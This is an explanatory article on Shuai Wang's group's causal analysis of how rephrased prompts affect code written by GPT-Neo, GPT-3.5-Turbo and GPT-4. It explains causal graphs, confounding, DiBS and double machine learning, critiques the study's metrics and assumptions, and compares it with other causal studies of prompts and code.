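# The causal analysis of AI code generation by Shuai Wang's group

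## The question and the causal ideas behind it

Language models can write programs from a description in ordinary language, called a prompt. How well the code works depends partly on the prompt's wording. Shuai Wang's group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) has tried to find out which aspects of the wording matter, using causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the consequences of changing something. In the group's central study, the researchers had a language model rephrase programming problems in various ways, collected the code that three models wrote for them, and used these data to derive a diagram of what affects what.

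The study starts from the puzzle that two prompts with the same meaning can yield different programs. In the researchers' example, both prompts request the first letter of each word in a text, but one wording led the model to write a program that capitalized the letters instead. The task was no harder in that wording, so difficulty can't explain the failure.

A single pair of programs is weak evidence, though, because a language model's output is partly random and the same prompt may produce two different programs. The researchers accept this and hold that anyone judging a prompt should look at the whole distribution of code it produces. At this stage they don't promise that rephrasing helps, only that it changes how often the code passes its tests, how often it contains syntax errors and how often one prompt yields identical programs.

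Benchmark scores can rank models, but they usually don't show how rewording a request would change the code. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with tests, and a model's score is usually some average of how well its code does on them. Each problem normally comes in a single wording, so a programmer who got bad code from a model can't learn from the score whether to shorten the request, simplify its vocabulary or leave it alone.

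If the programmer rewrites a prompt by trial and error, it is hard to tell which change improved the code, because each rewrite changes many properties at once. A shorter version will probably also have a different mix of words, fewer numbers and names, and simpler sentences, and any of these might be the reason the code improves. There is also no agreed measure of a good prompt for comparing two versions before running them. The researchers therefore measured a large set of linguistic features, meaning properties of the text such as vocabulary variety or the number of named entities, and asked which of them affect the code.

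They also wanted a method that needs only a model's inputs and outputs. Two of their three models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, were available to them only through an online interface that takes and returns text. (The third was GPT-Neo, a much smaller model with 2.7 billion parameters.) The internal workings of a large model are also very hard to interpret, even with full access. The drawback of this method is that it can at best link a property of the prompt to a property of the code, without explaining how the model gets from one to the other.

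### The authors and the two versions

Zhenlan Ji, Pingchuan Ma, Zongjie Li and Shuai Wang first released the study as a preprint in October 2023. Wang's page at HKUST lists AI security, software security and data privacy as the main research areas, and the other three as former doctoral students. Li wrote a thesis on neural models of code, while Ma and Ji wrote theirs on causality. Ma developed new algorithms for inferring causal diagrams from data in *Algorithms, Applications, and Verification of Causal Structure Learning*. Ji's starting point in *Causality-Driven Interpretation and Inspection of Deep Learning Systems* was that the usual ways of testing and interpreting neural networks often rest on correlations, which can mislead. The code-generation study became the third part of Ji's thesis.

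A revised version appeared in June 2025 at ISSTA, a software testing conference, in Trondheim. It had a new title, *Causality-Aided Evaluation and Explanation of Large Language Model-based Code Generation*, and a fifth author, Zhaoyu Wang, a doctoral student at HKUST. The two abstracts are almost identical, so the central claims changed little in the twenty months between versions. Lyu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CAM*, have since applied causal analysis to software in which several language-model agents divide up the programming.

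### Graphs, interventions and confounders

A causal graph is a diagram in which each point stands for a variable and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The arrows can't form a loop, so the technical name is "directed acyclic graph". Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which variables somebody has chosen to include, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). For example, one graph might have an arrow straight from an instruction to shorten a problem to the number of syntax errors. If vocabulary variety is added as a variable, the instruction may turn out to affect the number of errors by changing vocabulary variety.

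The encyclopedia's example is a gas grill. The knob sets the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. An intervention on the flame sets it by outside means, such as pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match, regardless of what the knob and the igniter are doing. In the graph, this removes only the arrows that point into the flame. The intervention changes how the meat cooks but doesn't move the knob.

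Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. If you see a low flame, you can infer that the knob controlling it is probably set low, but if you set the flame low yourself without using the knob, the flame tells you nothing about the knob's setting. Statisticians use the "do-operator" for interventions, writing do(X = x) when X has been set to x from outside and X = x when X happened to have that value.

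The distinction matters because of confounders, variables that affect both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) illustrates the problem with a job-training program. (This is the statistician Linbo Wang of Toronto, not one of the HKUST authors.) People with more education or stronger motivation may be more likely both to enroll and to find work, even without the program. The difference in employment between those who enrolled and those who didn't will then include some of the effect of education and motivation.

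The quantity that the HKUST group wants is the average treatment effect, the mean change in an outcome Y when a cause X is set to one value instead of another:

E[Y | do(X = x1)] − E[Y | do(X = x2)]

E stands for the average. For example, X can be 1 when a rephrasing instruction such as "make it shorter" is used and 0 when it isn't, and Y can be the pass rate, the share of test cases that the code passes. The formula then gives the average change in pass rate from using the instruction.

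Nobody can read this off raw data in general, because data record what X happened to be. Under certain conditions, though, there is a way round. Write L for the confounders. For a cause that is either present or absent, the analyst compares outcomes with and without it among cases that share the same value of L, and then averages those differences over all values of L:

average over L of { E[Y | X = 1, L] − E[Y | X = 0, L] }

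In the training example, this means comparing enrolled and unenrolled people with the same education and motivation. The comparison works only if L covers every confounder that matters and if treated and untreated cases can both occur at every value of L. The first condition is harder to be sure of, because the data don't include unmeasured confounders.

The preprint also uses the word "counterfactual" loosely. It applies the word to the values x1 and x2 because the data may not contain one or both of them. Wang and colleagues reserve it for a different kind of question, which they illustrate with a bet. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly calling a coin toss, and you say heads and lose. On average, calling heads rather than tails makes no difference to your winnings. But given that you called heads and lost, calling tails would have made you $10,000 richer. The first answer is interventional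 and the second is counterfactual. Counterfactual answers usually require much stronger assumptions, often ones that no data can test.

The average treatment effect is of the first kind. It can be used to support the advice that shorter prompts do better on average, but not to determine whether a particular program that failed would have worked with a shorter prompt.

### Prompt quality, code quality and difficulty

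The authors show how an analysis can go wrong with three variables: the quality of a prompt (X), the quality of the code (Y) and the difficulty of the programming problem (Z). Difficulty is the confounder. A hard problem is harder to describe well, and also harder to solve from even a good description. So the graph has arrows from Z to X and from Z to Y, along with the arrow of interest from X to Y. Suppose the relations are

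X = 2Z + b1

Y = 10X + Z + b2

where b1 and b2 are constants. (For the signs to make sense, Z has to be scored so that a higher number means an easier problem.) The true effect of the prompt can be read from the second line. Improve the prompt by one unit, leave the problem as it is, and code quality rises by 10.

Now put the first equation into the second:

Y = 10(2Z + b1) + Z + b2 = 21Z + 10b1 + b2

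X has dropped out. Anyone who knows the difficulty of a problem can predict the quality of the code perfectly without looking at the prompt, and an analyst who took this formula for a description of how the system works would conclude that prompts have no effect. With both constants set to zero, the numbers look like this:

| Z | X observed | Y observed | Y predicted from Z alone | Y after someone raises X by 1 |
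|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 21 | 21 | 31 |
| 2 | 4 | 42 | 42 | 52 |
| 3 | 6 | 63 | 63 | 73 |

The prediction from Z matches every observed value but is off by 10 for every value in the last column. It relies on X following Z, and setting X from outside breaks that link. So a model can predict very well and still be useless for deciding what to change.

Leaving out Z causes a different error. In the table, Y is always 10.5 times X, so simply comparing better prompts with worse ones gives an effect of 10.5 per unit, when the true effect is 10. The error is small only because difficulty has a small direct effect in this example. If the second equation were Y = X + 10Z, the same comparison would give 6 when the true effect is 1.

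Even including both variables in the analysis fails with these data, because each level of difficulty occurs with exactly one level of prompt quality. The expressions 10X + Z, 10.5X and 21Z therefore give identical numbers in every row. The authors left random noise out of their equations because it averages to zero. If some noise is put back into the first equation, equally difficult problems will have prompts of differing quality. The prediction from Z is then right only on average, and an analyst with enough data can recover the 10 and the 1, because some of the variation in the prompt does not come from the problem.

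Rephrasing creates that variation deliberately by giving one problem several wordings. It also brings the study closer to an experiment than most causal work on existing data. Ma calls randomized experiments the gold standard for inferring causes and notes that cost or ethics often rule them out. They work because chance decides who gets the treatment, so nothing about the subject can influence that decision. Prompts raise no ethical obstacle, and a researcher can send the same problem to the same model with and without an instruction, while a doctor can't both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated at the same moment. If the researcher chooses the instruction without regard to the problem, the problem's difficulty doesn't influence the choice and can't confound the instruction's effect.

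The linguistic features are a harder case because nobody sets them directly. Vocabulary variety, for instance, results from the rephrasing and depends on both the original problem and the instruction. Difficulty can therefore confound a feature's effect on the code, as it does in the example. The preprint's graphs contain rephrasing instructions, linguistic features and measurements of the code, but not difficulty, even though the group's problem collection has difficulty labels. The authors assume that their 255 linguistic features are enough to capture how a prompt interacts with everything else. That might be roughly true if hard problems read differently from easy ones in ways that the features measure. If the features miss those differences, difficulty could still confound the estimated effects.

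It is also less clear what it would mean to intervene on a feature. Wang and colleagues list as a basic assumption of causal inference that a treatment must not come in several versions. They cite obesity as a classic violation, because people reach the same body mass index by different routes, which may affect the heart differently. Vocabulary variety seems to have the same problem. A writer could raise it by replacing repeated words with synonyms, which might make the model's output worse, or by adding an explanation in new words, which might improve it. Both changes could raise variety by the same amount, and a single average effect would not distinguish them.

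## Learning a causal graph from rephrased prompts

Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Explaining Large Language Model-Based Code Generation*, drew their problems from APPS, a collection of 10,000 Python programming problems, each with a difficulty label, a few correct solutions and a set of test cases. The authors collected 6,000 data points for each of the three models that wrote code. A data point is one wording of one problem, with measurements of that wording and of the resulting code. The authors don't report how many different problems the 6,000 wordings came from.

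### From problems to measurements

The authors used GPT-3.5-Turbo for all the rewriting because they judged GPT-4 to be more than the job needed and GPT-Neo couldn't do it acceptably. Each request followed a template that told the model to keep the problem's "original meaning and structure" and had slots for a style, a role and a scenario. The authors drafted 22 phrases for these slots, which gave over a hundred combinations. Running them all would have cost too much, so they used expert judgment and a small pilot study to choose 12 rephrasing instructions. Six ask for a style (longer, shorter, more formal, more fluent, more technical, more logical), three assign a role such as senior Python programmer, and three set a scenario, such as someone wanting a problem they wrote made clearer.

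The instructions are less distinct than their short names. The "Formal" instruction is to write a version that is "more formal and clear", and four of the other five style instructions also include clarity. The template also includes a request for a version that will help with code generation. An effect of "Formal" therefore comes from asking GPT-3.5-Turbo for both formality and clarity, and another model might respond differently to the same request.

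The three models that wrote the code are now outdated. When the authors ran the study, GPT-4 was the state of the art and GPT-3.5-Turbo was the most widely used model. The third, a version of GPT-Neo, came from the creators of APPS, and the authors suspect that training on APPS had led it to memorize pieces of solutions. Each model wrote three programs per prompt, which is a small sample given that the authors want to judge a prompt by the whole distribution of code it produces.

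To describe the prompts, the authors computed 255 linguistic features with published tools. Some are simple counts of nouns or verbs. Others measure how deeply the phrases of a sentence nest inside one another, or how familiar the words are. For the code they used ten metrics:

- the pass rate, the rate of runtime errors and the number of syntax errors
- reference similarity, measured once with BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and once with CodeBLEU, which also compares program structure
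- the similarity of the three programs to one another, again with both measures
- the share of tests on which the program ran out of time
- the number of violations of Python's style guide
- the number of possible security bugs that Semgrep, an automatic code checker, flagged

### The search for a graph

The 12 instructions, 255 features and 10 metrics make 277 variables, which is too many to try every possible causal graph. There are 25 possible graphs for three variables and about 4 × 10^18 for ten.

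The authors removed features that showed no correlation before the search, and any variables without arrows after it. The final graph has 45 variables and 192 arrows for GPT-Neo, 50 and 177 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 45 and 180 for GPT-4. Since no graph has more than 50 variables of any kind, the authors removed at least 205 of the 255 features for every model.

They also used the order of events, in which an instruction shapes the text and the text then shapes the code. They ran one search on the instructions and features and another on the features and metrics, then joined the results. The known order fixes the direction of every arrow between the groups. Because the graph can't have an arrow straight from an instruction to a metric, this method makes the strong assumption that an instruction affects the code only through the measured features.

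Removing uncorrelated features is riskier than it looks. The authors justify it by saying that a lack of correlation usually means that two variables are unconnected in the causal graph. But the assumption they state formally, the global Markov assumption, runs in the opposite direction: if the graph separates two variables, they are independent in the data. Inferring the graph from the data also requires faithfulness, the assumption that effects don't cancel out.

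A prompt feature can easily have opposite effects that cancel out. If extra detail in a problem helps a model by removing ambiguity but hurts it equally by making the text longer, the amount of detail will have no correlation with the pass rate. A curved relation can also hide an effect. If prompts of medium length work best, length may show no linear correlation with success. Ji and colleagues write that the effects of prompts are often "non-linear and non-monotonic", which makes a filter based on correlation an odd choice.

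For the search itself they used DiBS, an algorithm that Lorch, Schölkopf and colleagues (2021), in *DiBS*, designed to estimate how probable different graphs are. Most of the difficulty in searching for a graph comes from the fact that an arrow is either there or not, so there is no way to improve a graph by small adjustments. DiBS gets round this by working with probabilities. Each variable i has two lists of numbers, u_i for its role as a cause and v_i for its role as an effect, and the probability of an arrow from i to j is

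p(i → j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α u_i · v_j))

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Because u and v are separate, an arrow from i to j can be likely while the reverse arrow is unlikely. The algorithm adjusts all these numbers in small steps, toward graphs that fit the data well and away from graphs with loops. During the search, α grows, which pushes every probability toward 0 or 1. The penalty on loops also grows.

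DiBS returns a collection of graphs (30 in most of the experiments by Lorch and colleagues), so a user can see which arrows appear in nearly all of them and which in only half. Ji and colleagues report one graph per model and give no probabilities, so a reader can't tell which of the roughly 180 arrows are well supported.

Any search of this kind may be unable to determine the direction of some arrows. If two features, A and B, rise and fall together, a graph with an arrow from A to B can fit the data as well as one with an arrow from B to A. One standard scoring rule that Lorch and colleagues used gives such graphs the same score by design. The two-step search solves this problem for arrows between the groups, but not for arrows between two features or between two metrics.

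Lorch and colleagues tested DiBS mostly on simulated data, where the true graph is known, and it did well compared with other methods. Their test on real data used 7,466 measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells, for which biologists have an established network. They scored each method by how reliably it gave real arrows more confidence than absent ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfection. The best version of DiBS scored 0.647, which was the highest of any method they compared but not far above guessing. The HKUST study had four times as many variables and somewhat less data, though knowing the order of the three groups should have made its task easier by some unknown amount.

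### Estimating the effects

Once they had a graph, the authors estimated average treatment effects by double machine learning, which Chernozhukov and colleagues introduced in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Causal Parameters* (2016). Let X be the cause, Y the outcome and W the confounders. One model predicts Y from W, and another predicts X from W. Subtracting the predictions from the actual values leaves residuals, the parts of X and Y that the confounders don't account for. A third model then estimates how the residuals of Y change with those of X.

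The authors' difficulty example shows why this works. In it, code quality is Y = 10X + Z, and prompt quality X is on average twice the problem's easiness Z. For problems with Z = 2, the average prompt quality is 4 and the average code quality is 42. If one of these problems has a better prompt, with X = 4.5, its code quality is 10 × 4.5 + 2 = 47. The residuals are 0.5 for the prompt and 5 for the code, and dividing 5 by 0.5 recovers the true effect of 10.

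The calculation needs Z. If W leaves out difficulty, both residuals still contain it and the ratio will be wrong, however good the prediction models are. In the 2016 paper's terms, the result is a causal effect if X is as good as randomly assigned among cases with the same W. Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues likewise stress in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) that the method can't replace careful reasoning about such assumptions.

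Flexible prediction models can partly memorize their training data, which distorts the residuals. The usual remedy is cross-fitting, which splits the data into parts and predicts each part with models trained on the others. Even with cross-fitting, the estimated effect can depend heavily on the choice of prediction model. Ahrens and colleagues reanalyzed data on how pay affects the time it takes to fill jobs on an online labor platform, where some of the confounders were texts. Different reasonable models gave estimates far enough apart to change the economic conclusion. Ji and colleagues used a standard software package, EconML, but they don't report which prediction models they chose or whether others would have given similar effects.

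Their analysis algorithm uses these estimates in two stages. For a given instruction, it first estimates the average treatment effect on every code metric and keeps the three metrics with the largest effects, positive or negative. It keeps three even if all the effects are tiny, and the authors give no margins of error to show which effects might be zero.

The second stage looks for the features through which the instruction affects the metrics. For each of the three metrics, the algorithm lists every feature from which a path of arrows leads to that metric. It then estimates how much the metric would change if each feature moved from its average value without the instruction to its average value with it. For example, if vocabulary variety averages 0.5 without "make it shorter" and 0.6 with it, the algorithm estimates how much the pass rate would change if variety rose from 0.5 to 0.6. It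 treats the features with the largest estimated effects as mainly responsible, and the authors list two of them for each metric.

The sum of these estimates could be larger or smaller than the instruction's total effect, because the algorithm changes one feature at a time. If sentence length affects vocabulary variety, and variety affects the code, the same influence can be counted under both features.

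### How well the graphs predict the code

The authors had no true graph to compare theirs with, so they evaluated each graph by using it to predict the code metrics from the instructions and the linguistic features of the original prompt. They report R², the share of the variation in a metric that the predictions account for.

| Code metric | GPT-Neo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
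| Runtime errors | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Syntax errors | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Reference similarity (BLEU) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Reference similarity (CodeBLEU) | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Similarity among the three programs (BLEU) | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Similarity among the three programs (CodeBLEU) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Timeouts | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Style violations | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
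| Security warnings | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

The perfect score in the last row is uninformative because Semgrep found no security problems in GPT-Neo's code, and always predicting zero was therefore correct. It found 13 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 4 for GPT-4, too few to learn from, and the authors dropped the metric from the rest of their analysis.

The other scores are high, and Ji and colleagues take them as evidence that the graphs are accurate. High scores don't establish that, because in their own difficulty example, a formula that left out the prompt predicted code quality perfectly.

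An R² of 0.84 for the pass rate could come mostly from recognizing hard problems by their language. The features of the original prompt are the same for every rewrite of a problem, so they can help distinguish problems but not rewrites of the same problem. For example, if a model passes 20% of the tests on one problem and 80% on another, and a shorter wording raises both figures by five points, then ignoring the wording and predicting 22.5% for the first problem and 82.5% for the second gives an R² of 0.99. The effect of the wording, which is what the study is about, barely affects the score because almost all of the variation is between the problems.

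The authors also don't report whether they tested the predictions on data held out from the search. If they didn't, or if rewrites of the same problem appeared in both the search data and the test data, memorization could have raised the scores further. A more informative test would be to predict the difference between two wordings of the same problem, using problems that were not used in the search.

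### Effects of instructions and explanations through features

The study makes claims about how an instruction affects the code and about which features are responsible. These two kinds of claim deserve different amounts of trust.

If the authors assigned instructions without regard to the problem, they could estimate an instruction's effect by comparing average outcomes with and without it, and wouldn't need the causal graph or double machine learning. Ji describes the rephrasing as a way to introduce "controlled variations", which suggests they did something like this, but the preprint doesn't explain how they matched instructions to problems. If they tended to use "make it longer" on short problems, for example, the comparison would mix the instruction's effect with the effects of other differences between short and long problems.

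The baseline for measuring an instruction's effect is also unclear. The preprint's introduction describes a comparison with the original prompt, but the algorithm compares cases where the instruction is on with cases where it is off, and the "off" cases can include rewrites made under other instructions. The difference matters in the pilot study, where asking for a shorter version raised the share of identical programs by 5.3 percentage points over the original prompt, but asking for a rewrite with no style instruction raised it by 2.9 points. More than half of the apparent effect of "shorter" may come just from having GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite the problem.

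These faults can be repaired. The explanations through features have deeper problems, including the missing difficulty variable. The authors could have helped by adding the APPS difficulty label to the graph or by comparing rewrites only within each problem, but neither change would address rewrites that alter a prompt's meaning.

The authors write that rephrasing leaves the meaning of a problem unchanged, but they don't report checking this. A model that condenses a problem may drop a condition that the tests depend on. The code then fails because the prompt no longer describes the task, but the features capture only the lower word count and perhaps a change in vocabulary variety. The analysis would therefore attribute the failure to those features instead of the missing condition.

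An example the authors use for another purpose shows how little of this the features might pick up. They changed a request to count the lowercase letters in a text into a request to count the uppercase letters, and GPT-Neo wrote the same code for both, although the two requests call for different programs. "Lowercase" and "uppercase" have the same number of letters and syllables and are the same part of speech, so the counts, the sentence structure and the vocabulary variety stay the same. Only a measure of something like word familiarity could change, and that has nothing to do with why the right answer changed. The assumption that the 255 features are enough therefore fails here.

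A change of meaning is less of a problem for the estimated effect of an instruction. If GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes drops a condition when told to shorten a problem, and the code then fails, that failure is part of the instruction's effect, and a programmer considering that instruction would want it counted.

The features also overlap heavily. The authors attribute some effects on GPT-Neo to the "root" type-token ratio and others to the "corrected" one, both measures of vocabulary variety. By the standard definitions, the root version is the number of distinct words divided by √N, where N is the total number of words, and the corrected version divides by √(2N) instead. The corrected version is therefore always about 0.71 times the root version, so no data could show that only one of them affects the code. Other pairs of features overlap less, but it will still be hard for a search to distinguish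 near-copies, and a slightly different sample might change the result.

In *CodeSCM*, Gupta, Bhatt and Jana (2025) chose treatments that are easier to control. They treat the prompt's meaning as an unmeasured variable between the prompt and the generated code, and they intervene on whole parts of the prompt: its natural-language description, code, and input-output examples. A researcher can change an example without changing the rest of the prompt, though the results are coarser than a list of linguistic features.

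## What the prompt study found and how it compares with other evidence

Before building any causal graphs, Ji and colleagues ran a small pilot. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite programming problems to be longer, shorter or more formal, or rewrite them with no style instruction at all. They then compared the resulting code with code from the original wording. The changes, in percentage points, were:

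| Rewrite | Pass rate | Programs with syntax errors | Identical programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | +0.95 | −0.13 | −1.84 |
| Shorter | −0.29 | +0.90 | +5.34 |
| More formal | +0.61 | −0.67 | +0.11 |
| No style instruction | 0.00 | +0.26 | +2.90 |

The pass rate hardly changed between versions of the prompt. Wang's group reports neither the number of problems nor margins of error, and differences this small could easily be noise. If the group tested 1,000 programs for each version and half of them passed, chance alone could shift the difference between two versions by about two points. The largest change was in how often a prompt yielded identical programs, but that doesn't show whether the programs were correct, since a model can write the same wrong program every time.

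### Effects of the instructions

For each of the 12 rephrasing instructions, the main analysis lists the three most affected code metrics for each model, with the direction of each effect but not its size.

For GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, longer and more formal prompt rewrites lowered reference similarity, while shorter and more fluent ones raised it. The authors think that longer versions add unnecessary or misleading details, and that formal language complicates the logic of a problem. They didn't test either explanation. The same instruction also affected the models differently. "Shorter" had its largest effect on syntax errors for GPT-Neo, on reference similarity for GPT-3.5-Turbo and on the pass rate for GPT-4.

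The three roles and three scenarios give 18 listed effects per model. Wang's group counts 13 of them as positive for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 15 for GPT-4, while GPT-Neo did poorly. The group doesn't explain what "positive" means for a metric like the number of syntax errors, where an increase is bad. Only 3 of the 36 effects listed for the two newer models involve the pass rate.

The paper illustrates GPT-Neo's memorization with the letter-counting example, in which the model wrote the same code for lowercase and uppercase letters, but one example can't show how often this happens.

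There is some evidence of memorization in larger models too. Gupta and colleagues replaced the function names in their prompts with a standard name, and GPT-4 Turbo still used the original name in 11.5% of the problems in one benchmark and 7.2% in another. It may have guessed some of these names from the problem descriptions.

### The authors' advice

Ji and colleagues make three recommendations:

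- Treat the model as an "ignorant idler": remove redundant information and make the problem easier to understand, and don't expand it or state it formally.
- Be careful when an unreasonable linguistic feature keeps appearing as the explanation for an effect, because the model may have overfitted to its training data.
- Use roles and scenarios with large models, and simple instructions such as "make it more concise" with small ones.

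The advice on roles doesn't follow from the experiment. People usually give the role to the model that does the work, but the experiment gave it to GPT-3.5-Turbo for rewriting the problem, and the model that wrote the code received only the rewritten version. So the experiment can show whether a model playing a senior programmer writes better problem statements, but not whether it writes better code. It also can't show that GPT-Neo is too small for role-playing, because GPT-Neo was never assigned a role.

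The warning about unreasonable features is sensible, but the authors apply it unevenly. For GPT-Neo, the variety of determiners (words like "the" and "each") appears 12 times among the main explanations, which the authors take as a sign of overfitting. For GPT-4, the number of amounts of money per sentence is listed as an explanation for 12 of the 18 effects of style instructions. The authors call features of this type "intuitive and reasonable", but it is hard to see why mentions of money should matter so much. One possible reason is that the rewriting template asks for mathematical symbols in LaTeX, which usually puts dollar signs around formulas, so the software that counted amounts of money may have been counting formulas.

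In the pilot, longer and more formal prompts had slightly higher pass rates, while shorter ones had a slightly lower pass rate and more syntax errors. These differences are too small to justify the opposite of the paper's advice on length, but they don't support that advice either.

The main analysis can disagree with the pilot because it mostly covers other metrics. Of the 36 largest effects of style instructions on the two newer models, 15 are on reference similarity and only 2 are on the pass rate. The authors describe one of those two, the effect of "shorter" on GPT-4, as beneficial. This is some evidence for their advice, but it is hard to know how much without an effect size or a margin of error.

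The rest of the case for short prompts depends on whether similarity to a known solution measures quality, and it seems to be a poor measure. Two correct programs can use different algorithms and share few words. But GPT-Neo's program for counting uppercase letters differs from a correct one by a single word, so it would score very high on similarity while failing most tests.

The models' scores on the original prompts are even stronger evidence against the metric. GPT-Neo's reference similarity was 0.71, compared with 0.50 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.49 for GPT-4. By this measure, the smallest model was by far the best at writing code, but it probably scored so high because it had trained on these problems.

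### Searching for better combinations

Wang's group also used the graphs to choose combinations of instructions through a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. The algorithm represents each combination as a string of ones and zeros, so 100000 means "shorter" alone and 110000 means "shorter" and "more fluent" together. It scores the strings, keeps the best ones and makes new strings from them by swapping sections between pairs and randomly flipping digits. For example, swapping the middle two digits of 110000 and 001110 gives 111100 and 000010. The algorithm then scores the new strings and repeats the process.

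The group used the causal graph to estimate the reference similarity that each combination of instructions would produce. The search therefore didn't require generating code with each combination and comparing it with reference solutions, as scoring ordinarily would. The group may not have needed a genetic algorithm, because six instructions allow only 64 combinations and all 12 allow 4,096, few enough for a computer to score every one this way.

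They compared the chosen combination with the original prompt and with the best single instruction. Reference similarity, measured with BLEU, changed as follows:

| Model | Original prompt | Best single instruction | Combination from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 0.7071 | −0.1367 | −0.0965 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.5014 | +0.0239 | +0.0531 |
| GPT-4 | 0.4867 | +0.0454 | +0.0753 |

For the two newer models, the search raised similarity by about 11% and 15% of its original value and did better than any single instruction. This is a more useful test of the graphs than predicting existing data, because the group used the graphs to choose a change and then made it. Comparing the result with random combinations of instructions would have made the test stronger, since several instructions together might often do better than one.

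The study didn't target pass rate, and the authors don't report whether the new prompts produced more working programs. They call the results "highly encouraging" for generating high-quality code, but a gain in reference similarity can't support a claim that strong.

The result for GPT-Neo also fits poorly with their account of memorization. They argue that memorization makes GPT-Neo insensitive to rephrasing, but rephrasing lowered its similarity by more than it raised that of either newer model. Perhaps GPT-Neo can still recall a solution when one word of the problem changes, but not when the whole text does.

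### Other causal studies of prompts and code

In August 2023, Rodriguez-Cardenas, Palacio and colleagues introduced a benchmark called Galeras in *Benchmarking Causal Study to Interpret Large Language Models for Source Code* and used it to estimate the causal effects of two ways of prompting ChatGPT. The preprint of the HKUST study appeared two months later, so Ji and colleagues' claim to be the first to use causal analysis to examine how prompts affect generated code is too broad. They have a better claim to novelty in learning a graph that connects linguistic features to code.

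In the Galeras study, ChatGPT completed about 2,900 Python functions from popular software projects. The control prompt only asked it to complete the function. One alternative added instructions, such as to return only code. The other used two prompts, which included a description of what the function does and a request to remove comments and optimize the code. The researchers measured how similar each output was to the original function, based on the number of character edits needed to turn one into the other. After adjusting for prompt size and several measures of code length, they estimated that the effect on similarity was −5.1% for the added instructions and +3.3% for the two-prompt method.

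The causal adjustment changed little, since these numbers are close to the raw differences. Average similarity was 0.40 for the control, 0.35 with the added instructions and 0.43 with the two prompts. The adjustment is also questionable because it controls for the prompt's size, which depends on the prompting method. Adjusting for a consequence of the treatment can remove part of its effect. Some robustness checks also failed, though only with one of the three estimation methods. In one, the researchers replaced the real treatment with a random one, which should give an effect near zero, and got 298%. Even if the +3.3% is right, it isn't an effect of wording alone, because the two-prompt method gave ChatGPT more information.

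Gupta and colleagues drew a clearer line between information and form, and they measured whether the code passed its tests. They removed one part of a prompt at a time and recorded how far accuracy fell. In separate runs they altered the part without changing its meaning, for example by inserting code that does nothing, or by replacing an example that says the output equals 4 with one that says it is at least 4 and at most 4. For GPT-4 Turbo, accuracy with the full prompt was 81.7% on one benchmark, HumanEval+, and 72.7% on another, mMBPP+. It fell by these numbers of percentage points:

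| Part of the prompt | HumanEval+, removed | HumanEval+, altered | mMBPP+, removed | mMBPP+, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description in ordinary language | 42.1 | 1.2 | 19.1 | 4.3 |
| Meaningful function name | 18.9 | 1.8 | 42.9 | 2.8 |
| Input-output examples | 5.5 | 2.4 | 12.3 | 6.3 |
| Other code | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.0 |

With one exception in the last row, removing a part hurt more than altering it, often by a factor of ten or more. The 42.9-point drop may be partly an artifact, because it came with a large rise in runtime errors, which suggests that some programs no longer fitted the tests. Gupta and colleagues assume no confounders, but that matters little here because they made the prompt changes themselves and used the same problems before and after.

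In *A Causal Perspective on Measuring, Explaining and Mitigating Smells in LLM-Generated Code*, Velasco, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2025) studied code smells, a different kind of quality problem. Code smells are patterns that make a program harder to read or maintain, such as a variable that nothing uses. The researchers scored each smell from 0 to 1 by the probability the model assigned to the pieces of text that make it up. They tested four prompts on CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model: a bare function, a plain request to complete the code, an instruction to act as an expert engineer who writes clean code, and a list of smells to avoid.

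The more detailed prompts lowered the scores of most, but not all, of the code smells the researchers list. The score for a missing blank line at the end of a file fell by about 0.5 with any of the three added texts, even the plain request, so specific advice about quality can't explain the drop. The score for putting several statements on one line rose by 0.10 to 0.15, although the researchers name this smell among their strongest improvements.

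In a follow-up, Velasco and colleagues told the model which smells to avoid and measured 500 new examples of each. The median score fell from 0.80 to 0.67 for raising overly general errors, from 0.76 to 0.72 for the missing blank line and from 0.52 to 0.23 for unused imports. Directly instructing the model that writes the code can therefore substantially affect a specific fault. They also found that their score was a better indicator of which programs had severe smells than BLEU or CodeBLEU, which is another reason not to treat similarity to reference code as a general measure of quality.

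### Wording and newer models

The 2026 studies don't run the same experiment on old and new models, so they can't show directly whether the effects of wording have shrunk. They do suggest that a prompt's style now matters little on average, but that missing information still matters a lot.

The best evidence comes from *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models as coding agents that could work through a whole software project to fix a bug or add a feature. The study took 381 tasks from two standard benchmarks and separated the information in each request from its style. Changing only the style had small effects that differed between models. For bug fixes, stating the desired behavior raised the success rate by about 8 percentage points, while steps for reproducing the bug and details of the user's system made no measurable difference. For new features, explaining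 the motivation raised the success rate by up to 7 points.

This supports half of the "ignorant idler" advice. A user can leave out unnecessary details, but a request that omits the desired behavior will do worse. Real users tend to omit it. Kim and colleagues found that 88% of real requests contained little beyond a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of benchmark tasks. When they rewrote the tasks to resemble real requests, the average success rate fell from 46.8% to 40.4%. They tested seven models, including none from OpenAI or Google and only a small one from Anthropic, so the drop might be smaller for the strongest models.

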